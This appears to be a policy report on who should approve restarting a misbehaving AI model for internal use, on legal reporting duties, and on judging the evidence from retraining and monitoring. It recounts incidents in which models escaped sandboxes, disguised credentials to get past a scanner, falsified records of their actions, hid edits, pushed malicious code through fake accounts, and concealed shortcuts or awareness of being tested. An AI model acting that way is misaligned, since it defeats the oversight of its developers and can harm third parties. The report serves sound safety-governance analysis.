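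| Outside body | Depends on the access it gets | Days or weeks | Potentially the best | Low, unless it needs the company's money or goodwill |

The research lead is the easiest to rule out. The lead's detailed knowledge of the project is valuable, but the lead can give it to the approver in a written statement. A project's staff may also know little about incidents elsewhere. In July, the information that should have prevented OpenAI's restart was spread among several teams, so the approver needs access to records from the whole company.

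A head of safety could decide quickly and would understand the evidence, but would need protection from the people who want to use the model again. A head of safety who reports to the head of research, or whose budget the CEO can cut after an unpopular refusal, has little independence. A fixed term would help, as would a rule that only the board can dismiss the person. Members of OpenAI's advisory group serve fixed terms, but the company's leadership decides whose terms are renewed.

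Anthropic announced in 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would become its Responsible Scaling Officer. A scientist of that rank can understand the evidence and stand up to a chief executive. But that person also has a large stake in the company's research and success, so the arrangement provides less independence than people would expect from the title.

Giving the decision to the CEO and a safety officer together combines authority with expertise. The CEO can order a powerful research team to stop, and can't later claim not to have known. The arrangement works best if either can refuse. If they disagree, the model should stay paused or restricted until they reach agreement or take it to the board. Without such a rule, the CEO's view will probably prevail.

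Anthropic's policy offers an argument against relying on the CEO alone. To prevent deliberate misuse by insiders, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls on highly capable models that even a company's chief executive could not easily bypass. It would be odd to have such controls and still let the CEO decide alone whether to resume using a model that has misbehaved.

A board committee is further from the daily pressure to produce results. OpenAI's board can already reverse a decision, but by the time it learns of one, the model may have been running for a week. That power works well for a public release that the company announces in advance, but for internal use, the company needs to tell the committee before it restarts the model. One director could be on call for urgent cases, and the full committee could confirm the decision later.

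An outside body would be the most independent, and Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. The obstacle at present is limited access. In November, OpenAI brought in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, after Altman had promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September. Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of that promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack.

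OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff whom the company hasn't approved in advance. This arrangement may be acceptable for a pilot study, but it would be a poor basis for approving the return of a dangerous model, because the most useful witness might be an engineer who complained on Slack. An approver who knows less than a junior employee would have to trust the company's own summary.

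Outsiders can also have conflicts of interest. An evaluator that depends on a company for access or income may hesitate to refuse approval. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers address this fairly well. They exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company and individuals with close personal ties to its staff, and they warn against reviewers whose success depends entirely on AI developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosure, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. A company could apply similar rules to its internal approver, for example by excluding anyone whose bonus depends on the paused project.

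For most high-grade uses, the best available approvers are probably the CEO and a protected safety officer, either of whom can refuse. They can act within a day and get any record in the company. The case for adding a board committee is strongest when the model would train its successor or help judge other models' safety. The executives' judgement is least reliable there, because those uses benefit the company most and their harms are the slowest and least visible. An outside body can't yet do the approvers' job, but it could test the evidence before they see it.

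### How nuclear facilities restart

The US Department of Energy separates these jobs when a nuclear facility restarts. The department owns laboratories and weapons plants that contractors run. Its Order 425.1D (2010) sets out how to verify that a facility is ready to start or restart, including after a shutdown the department ordered for safety reasons. The most hazardous cases get a full operational readiness review, and others get a smaller assessment.

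In a full review, the contractor first repairs the problem, trains the operators and has its own reviewers check the result. Its managers then declare in writing that the facility is ready. The department sends its own team only after that declaration, and team members may not review work they were responsible for. The team separates problems that the contractor must fix before the restart from those that can wait. The department identifies an official beforehand, called the startup authorization authority, who makes the final decision.

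OpenAI's restart on 7 July included little of this. Under a similar procedure, the project's managers would have had to declare that the server and the models were ready. Reviewers from another team could then have asked why agents had been using the server, and might have found the colleagues who already knew about the message board.

The comparison has limits. Full nuclear reviews can take weeks, which would be far too slow for most software. The department also owns the facility and can refuse a contractor's request. It wants the work done too, but it doesn't have to explain a missed deadline. An AI company lacks this separation because its CEO is in the position of both the contractor and the department.

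A company can still follow the same order of events faster. Its framework would name the approver and a deputy before any incident. After the project team declared in writing that the model was ready to return, two or three reviewers from outside the project might spend a few days checking that claim against the company's records and listing what the team must fix first. The reviewers would send their list to the approver and the board at the same time. The approver would decide only after seeing it, and the directors could object before the model started work again.

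## What laws and government agreements require

Two US state laws, the European Union's AI Act and a voluntary agreement with the White House affect a company's internal use of a model that has misbehaved. They mostly require developers to plan for and report risks, and let the company decide who approves continued use.

| Instrument | Does it cover a model that is never released? | Does it require a decision or a report? | Does it specify who decides? | What happens after a breach? |
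|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Reports, and a published account of how the company reviews risk before extensive internal use | No | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | Much the same as California | No | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Disputed | A decision that the risks are acceptable, for companies that signed the Code | No, but signatories must assign responsibility | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |
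| White House accord | Apparently during training, less clearly afterwards | Controls, audits and reports to a board committee | No | No legal penalty |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties are for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law took effect in January 2026.

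SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model in-house doesn't have to publish the transparency report required for a release. Other clauses do cover internal use. Each large developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the legal counterpart of the safety frameworks that companies already had.

The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it makes "the decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The legislature evidently expected somebody to make a decision before extensive internal use. But the company only has to describe this review, and it can give the decision to a chief executive, a committee or a research manager. The law also requires "internal governance practices" to make sure the company carries out its framework, but doesn't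 specify who should be in charge.

Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively". OpenAI's research model from the July break-in would be a hard case. Only a few staff used it, which doesn't sound extensive, but the company was running tens of thousands of agents.

Another clause, more relevant to dangerous dispositions, requires the framework to cover how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A framework that covers only criminal misuse of the company's products doesn't meet this requirement.

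SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This threshold is lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but escaping a sandbox to copy some test answers would not by itself meet either.

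### What California must hear about

Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Kwon and Casper note that the office receives a summary without the underlying test data, and that the law doesn't define which changes to a model require an update between reports.

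The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, and must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Most of the definition of a critical safety incident depends on harm that has already happened, such as a death after a company loses control of a model. One part covers a model's behaviour without requiring harm. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and the behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

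These conditions leave a lot of room for argument. In July, some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions during an evaluation, but the evaluation was designed to measure hacking, and OpenAI had not asked them to deceive anyone. A lawyer could also argue that the falsifications were aimed at an automated scorer and did not undermine OpenAI's monitoring.

The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that hid its edits to files is a clearer example of deception. Anthropic could still have argued that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk, since it later rated the model's overall risk from misaligned actions as very low. The company first judges whether an incident qualifies, and that judgement determines whether the state hears about it promptly.

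A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report, makes a materially misleading statement about its framework, or breaks the framework's rules. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. If going without a model costs a company $50 million a month, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than the cost of a one-day pause. The fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent, though a lawsuit might do more damage to the company's reputation.

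The law also protects some employees who object. A company may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the attorney general or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, or that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer outside the safety team might not qualify for the special protections, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

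### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and then rewrote it. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's online code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

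The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law. It has the same revenue and computing thresholds, definition of a critical safety incident, and clauses on extensive internal use and on models that circumvent oversight. It applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model trained in California could come under the Act if engineers in a Manhattan office use it, although the bill doesn't define what counts as operating in New York.

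Incident reports are due much sooner than in California. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. It can't postpone the deadline by delaying a formal finding while an investigation continues. The report goes to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

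The same New York office receives the summaries of internal-use risk. A developer needs the office's agreement to submit them on any schedule other than every three months, whereas in California the developer can set a reasonable schedule itself. The New York office can also pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate.

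New York comes closer than California to requiring permission to operate. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and contains no safety case. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or correct false information. It has no stated power to reject a complete statement because it considers the model dangerous.

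The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main safety duties and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. It allows the office to write further rules, which could require developers to report what happens after a critical safety incident. New York could use this power to make developers report a restart, which neither state law now requires.

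### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and, separately, the general-purpose models inside them. A system is roughly a model plus the software people use to work with it. Duties for a system can begin when a company puts it into service, which includes using it internally in the EU. Duties for a general-purpose model begin when the company places it on the market, so lawyers can disagree about how the Act applies to models that never leave the company.

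Kwon and Casper think the Act's wording suggests that it covers internal use. A developer that builds a coding tool for its own engineers has put a system into service for its "own use", and the Act covers the model once it is part of that system. Article 2(6) exempts models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, but a model that also fixes bugs in a commercial product would have trouble qualifying.

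There are also good arguments that the EU AI Act does not cover some internal use. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service. Recital 97, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act, also excludes a company's own model from the duties for models if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

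Much therefore depends on what counts as "essential". A model that writes most of the code for a company's public products probably does, because without it customers would get a different or later service. A research model like OpenAI's, which only a few people used, probably doesn't. Using a model to train its successor is harder to classify, because the successor may become a product but the older model never will. Location also matters, because use by engineers in Dublin is use in the EU. A company that confines the model to San Francisco has a stronger argument that it has not put anything into service in the EU.

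### The EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to continue developing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, to be acceptable. Of the four instruments, this one comes closest to requiring approval, though only for the models it covers.

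Signatories must also assign responsibility for systemic risk across their management and give someone the job of overseeing it. The Code doesn't require a particular officer to approve each use. A company could give that power to its chief executive, with a board committee overseeing the process, and still comply.

Researchers disagree about how much paperwork internal use requires. Maheshwari and colleagues treat both the Code and the two state laws as requiring reports on the risks of internal use. Kwon and Casper find that the detailed "Model Report" is due when a company places a model on the market, and that the main document for a purely internal system is the company's more general safety framework. If they are right, EU officials might know a company's overall procedure but very little about the particular model it wants to restart. Kwon and Casper add that the duty to report serious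 incidents applies throughout a model's life, and that developers decide which changes are "material" enough to require a new assessment.

The penalties are much larger than in the United States. The European Commission could fine a company with €40 billion in annual turnover up to €1.2 billion for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can also demand information, evaluate a model and require measures to reduce a serious systemic risk. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use that power.

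### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

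The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. A committee of independent directors will receive reports from all of them and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

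The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

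It is less clear whether the accord covers internal use. Webindia123 and Mascellino both report that the controls apply during "training and deployment", which would include an unreleased model while it is being trained. A finished model that only employees use is covered if "deployment" includes internal deployment. The two state laws don't define the word that way, but researchers often use it more broadly.

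The purpose of the accord supports the broader reading. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the companies' promise to guard against models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models had done this in internal tests, so it would make little sense to exclude the setting where the problem occurred. Even so, an auditor who finds that the controls work has not approved the use of a model, and neither has a board committee that receives the auditor's report.

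Newsday (2026) reports on an earlier, narrower federal arrangement. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can volunteer their most advanced systems for up to a month of national security vetting before public release. A model that a company does not plan to release would not trigger this vetting.

### A restart after three weeks

Suppose a large developer with offices in California and New York discovers on Monday 1 February 2027 that an unreleased model has bypassed its sandbox. Staff pause the model the same day and restart it on 22 February. The model had been doing ordinary coding work, and nobody was hurt. The developer's filing duties depend largely on whether the model also deceived the company.

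| Rule | If the model bypassed the sandbox openly | If it also deceived the developer to defeat monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably no incident report | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 February, if the conduct showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | Probably no incident report | Report to the Department of Financial Services' new office by 4 February, on the same condition |
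| EU Code, if the company signed it and the model is covered | Report to the EU's AI Office by 6 February if this was a serious cybersecurity breach | The same deadline, with a stronger case for reporting |
| White House accord | No government filing, but the internal team should make sure the fault is fixed | The same |

The New York date is right only if the developer had enough facts on 1 February to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. If it discovered the deception a week later, the 72 hours would start then. If the whole episode had happened before 1 January 2027, the New York duties would not have applied.

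Both states should also receive a summary of the developer's assessment of internal-use risk. If the company sends these summaries at the end of each quarter, the next is due on 31 March, more than five weeks after the restart. Neither state's law expressly requires a new assessment before the restart, so unless the developer's own framework requires one, it could rely on an old assessment and describe the episode later.

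None of the four instruments requires a separate filing for the restart. If the company materially changed its framework to permit the restart, both states would require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change made on Friday 19 February could remain unpublished until 21 March.

### Whether an official could forbid the restart

In California, the Office of Emergency Services could read the incident report, and the attorney general could later sue if the company had broken its framework, but SB 53 lets neither of them order the company to keep the model switched off. New York's office and attorney general could similarly penalise missing paperwork or a broken commitment, but the RAISE Act does not let them block a restart on safety grounds.

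The White House has no veto under the accord either. The Straits Times reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not say who would be on it. The accord relies on each company's own board to make sure problems are fixed.

The European Commission has the best chance of stopping internal use of the model, because it can require a company to reduce a serious systemic risk. Its clearest powers are to restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market, which are of little use against a model that was never on the market. An order to stop internal use would probably lead to a legal dispute over whether the EU AI Act covers the model. The Commission would also have to learn of the problem and evaluate it within three weeks.

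Both state laws leave existing legal duties in place, so a court might order a company to stop a model that was breaking into someone else's computers. The court would need evidence that some other law had been violated, and it would be responding to a particular harm, not routinely approving internal use.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the decision with the company, since officials may know much less about the model than its developers, and government approval could take longer than the repair. But officials can't challenge a bad decision in time if they learn of it weeks later. Notifying them before the restart would let them ask questions without making them responsible for every model.

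### Turning a company rule into a legal duty

A company can already make its own approval rule enforceable by including it in its published framework, because both states penalise large developers that fail to comply with their frameworks. If a framework requires the chief executive and the safety officer to agree in writing before a model with a known dangerous disposition returns to use, restarting the model without written agreement from both would be a violation. The attorney general would not have to prove that the model caused any harm.

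The sentence has to be in the framework that the company publishes to comply with these laws. Some companies keep a separate voluntary policy with more ambitious promises, and breaking one of those is not automatically a violation. The sentence also has to be specific, because a promise to involve "appropriate leadership" would leave the attorney general with little to enforce.

This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a precise rule exposes them to fines that a loose one would not. New York requires slightly more than California, because frameworks there must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. The state's new office could use its rulemaking power to explain what "in detail" means for internal use. Requiring each framework to give the approver's job title would be a modest start that leaves the company free to choose the person.

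## Judging the evidence for using the model again

A team that wants to use its model again can tell the approver either that the dangerous disposition is gone or that it remains but the safeguards will contain it. Teams easily blur these two claims by listing everything they have done since the incident, such as some retraining, a new monitor and a tighter sandbox. The approver should find out which claim the team is making before looking at any results, because good evidence for one can be nearly useless for the other.

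### Removal and containment

A team that claims to have removed the disposition from the model should be able to explain what caused it, what the team changed, and how the model now behaves in situations that the retraining did not cover. Going back to a version from before the model learned the disposition gives unusually direct evidence of removal. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward for honesty. The company resumed from a saved version that had not learned these habits, and changed the training environments. This dealt with the two known habits but did not prevent the misbehaviour that staff later saw in internal use.

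Usually the cause is harder to find. Anthropic tested one possible cause, cheating during training, by training a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and it had not behaved as badly before this training. The experiment is good evidence that cheating in training can produce such a disposition, but not that it caused any particular incident. When Anthropic investigated four real break-ins by its models in September, it found no single root cause.

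To claim containment, the team must assume that the model will misbehave again and show that the safeguards around it will stop it before it does serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, holds test environments to this standard. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that these environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

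If the model tries to leave its sandbox again and a monitor stops it, the attempt disproves the claim that the disposition is gone but supports the claim that the containment works.

### OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published an account of returning a misbehaving model to internal use. The general-purpose model, built to work on its own for very long periods, had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff used it under monitoring and saw failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

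Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it. During one evaluation, it spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox to post its results on a public site. Staff had told it to post them only on Slack, although the exercise's instructions asked for public posting. On another task, it searched for other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential to get past and openly wrote that it was doing so.

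The public post did no obvious damage, but OpenAI could not take it back. Although staff closed it quickly, other entrants had already seen the method, and a series of record-breaking submissions later used it.

OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It retrained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, partly by improving its memory for instructions during long runs. It also built a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it, because each step could look acceptable even when the sequence was not, and gave users a better view of what the model had done.

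To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of past episodes in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI reports that all the actions they missed were of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had not observed any serious circumvention of the safeguards.

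### How strong OpenAI's evidence was

The replay is mainly evidence that the safeguards can contain the model. They caught misaligned actions, so the model was still attempting them. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it replayed the episodes with the retrained version. If it did, the retraining had not removed the disposition.

OpenAI also doesn't give the number of episodes or the share of bad actions the safeguards caught before and after the changes. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from 20% to 60% or from 80% to 99%, and an approver might reasonably refuse in the first case and agree in the second.

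OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the model may not attempt the same action each time an episode is replayed, because its output is partly random and staff could not reconstruct the environment perfectly. If a replay passes without trouble, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may not have attempted the original action. The usual remedy is to run each episode many times both with and without the new safeguards, then compare the results.

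The episodes chosen for the replay also tested the safeguards on the kind of behaviour they were meant to catch, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying the model's failures. OpenAI reports that doing better on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is better evidence, but it gives no figures for that either.

Whoever rated the misses had a good deal of discretion. In one, the model unnecessarily started a second session with its permission checks turned off. In another, it explored its user's other machines and tried to enter colleagues' machines without a good reason. It failed to enter the colleagues' machines, but this looks a lot like the behaviour that led to the pause. In a third, the model issued a command that would have killed every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command did no harm because it timed out.

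It would be fairer to rate such an action by what would have happened if it had succeeded. Staff could write the severity scale before seeing the results, and someone outside the project could apply it. OpenAI does not identify who rated these misses. Anthropic's practice is similar. It gave a low severity rating to an incident in which another model, Mythos 5.1, exploited a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment.

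The weeks after the restart with no observed problems are useful evidence because they come from real work. But use was limited, and OpenAI has since adjusted its deliberately cautious initial safeguards to interrupt people less. A finding of "not observed" also depends on who is monitoring. When OpenAI published its account, it had only just connected its other models to the Hugging Face break-in, days after those models got in.

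OpenAI writes that "we concluded" it could restore limited access, but does not say who approved this. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) retells the company's account without adding independent evidence.

The evidence was probably good enough for OpenAI to give a limited group access under close monitoring. It would not have justified restoring everyone's access with ordinary controls.

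An outside reviewer with access to the records could have asked for the missing numbers. METR recently reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report without that access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked solely from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. A review like this can find gaps in an argument but can't establish whether the company counted its incidents correctly.

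### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a team retrains its model, runs 300 tests and sees no misbehaviour. The model might still misbehave occasionally, and the tests might have missed it by chance. If the model misbehaves in a fraction p of tests, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of roughly 3/n, or about 1% for 300 tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

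After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. If staff give the model 2,000 tasks a day, it would fail 20 times a day at the first rate and twice a day at the second. Two failures a day may be tolerable from a model that writes routine code, if someone catches them, but probably not from a model that can delete other people's work.

The approver also needs to know how often the model failed before the repair. If it misbehaved in 39% of trials, even ten clean trials would be persuasive, because an unchanged model would produce that result less than 1% of the time. Rare behaviour is much harder to rule out. Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. An unrepaired model that failed once in every 10,000 trials, on average, would still complete 3,000 trials without a failure 74% of the time.

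The same calculation shows that a small replay can establish little. If OpenAI had replayed 30 independent episodes and its safeguards had caught the misbehaviour in all of them, the safeguards could still miss up to about 10% of such episodes. The safeguards did miss some, so the upper bound would be higher.

Trials are often less independent than they look. A team might reach 3,000 trials by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the scenario almost entirely determines what the model does, the team has learned about only 30 situations, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. In Anthropic's September investigation, repeated samples from the same point in a run were so strongly correlated that collecting more would have added little precision.

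Graders also miss some failures, so UK AISI treats its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds. If a grader catches only half of all failures, n trials with no detected failures give an upper bound of about 6/n on the failure rate.

The bound's most serious weakness is that it applies only to work like the trials. Thousands of ten-minute tests can't rule out behaviour that appears after ten hours. Anthropic's four incidents all happened during hacking exercises, in runs that each lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic saw no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its audits before release. It had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so more trials of the old kind would not have helped.

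Some tests resemble internal use more closely. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a method for simulating a model at work inside an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as coding assistants in this kind of setting and found no confirmed sabotage. An approver should prefer such tests to general ones, but they only work if the model thinks the simulation is real.

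### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic tested models for one common dangerous disposition by putting them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counting how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. A team could easily present a drop like this as proof that the disposition had been removed.

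In a separate UK AISI test, however, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and the model may behave just as well when it suspects nothing, but testers have few cases in which to check this. If a model suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 clean trials, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't, and for those 40 the upper bound on the rate of bad behavior is 7.5%.

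Anthropic has looked for signs that the model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. Investigators reviewed transcripts of automated audits using tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored the transcripts. The judge linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An approver would need that estimate to decide how far to discount the 3.1%.

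If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is no reassurance that it hasn't detected the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Researchers also disagree about why newer models behave better. In July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI hacking exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Later models behaved better in simulated versions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree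 about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Better training would support a claim that the dangerous disposition has been removed, while awareness of the test would undermine it.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This counts against an objection a team may raise, that the model attacked only because it thought nobody was real. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as simulated in its reasoning.

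Testers can partly correct for a model recognising a test by suppressing its internal signs of recognition, as Anthropic did in Mythos Preview's first review. Outside evaluators usually can't do this because they lack access to the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without such access they may soon be unable to verify safety claims about loss of control. If someone claims that the dangerous disposition has been removed, the approver should ask for test results with and without the suppression. A large difference would be a reason to refuse approval.

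### Relying on what the model writes

A model that no longer writes out plans to take a forbidden shortcut may still be taking it. Many teams nonetheless judge a repair by reading the model's written reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone checking only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, when part of the change was that the model had stopped writing its shortcuts down.

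Google found the problem because it could compare the model's reasoning with its actions. An approver can require the same comparison, and should also ask whether any training since the incident rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself, because if it did, cleaner reasoning is no longer evidence of better behaviour.

A model's explanation of its own conduct can also mislead investigators. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. By September it had revised that view. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes this difference to biased reasoning and regrets basing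 such strong claims on what the model had written.

When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility more often but mostly carried on. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated unambiguously that the target was live on the public internet. An approver who had accepted the July explanation might have expected clearer instructions to fix the problem, but these results cast doubt on that.

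The search for other incidents deserves the same scepticism. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which the model had internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million then found no others as severe. A team that calls an incident isolated should have to state how many records it searched and how.

### Whether retraining carries over

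A claim that a dangerous disposition has been removed usually rests on retraining, so the claim's strength depends largely on whether the retrained behavior carries over to situations outside the training. Anthropic published two rather different findings on this in 2026.

In May, Kutasov and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that some alignment training carries over surprisingly well. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

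That last result is a problem for most repairs, because the obvious response to an incident is to train the model on similar incidents and then check that it handles them properly. The model may pass having learned only to recognise that kind of case. Tests based on the incident are still worth running, because a model that fails them is not ready. But evidence that the disposition is gone has to come from tests that the people doing the retraining have not seen.

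The second finding was more pessimistic. In December, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May experiments found that some kinds of training carry over on some tests, which is compatible with Lindsey's description of how such training often turns out.

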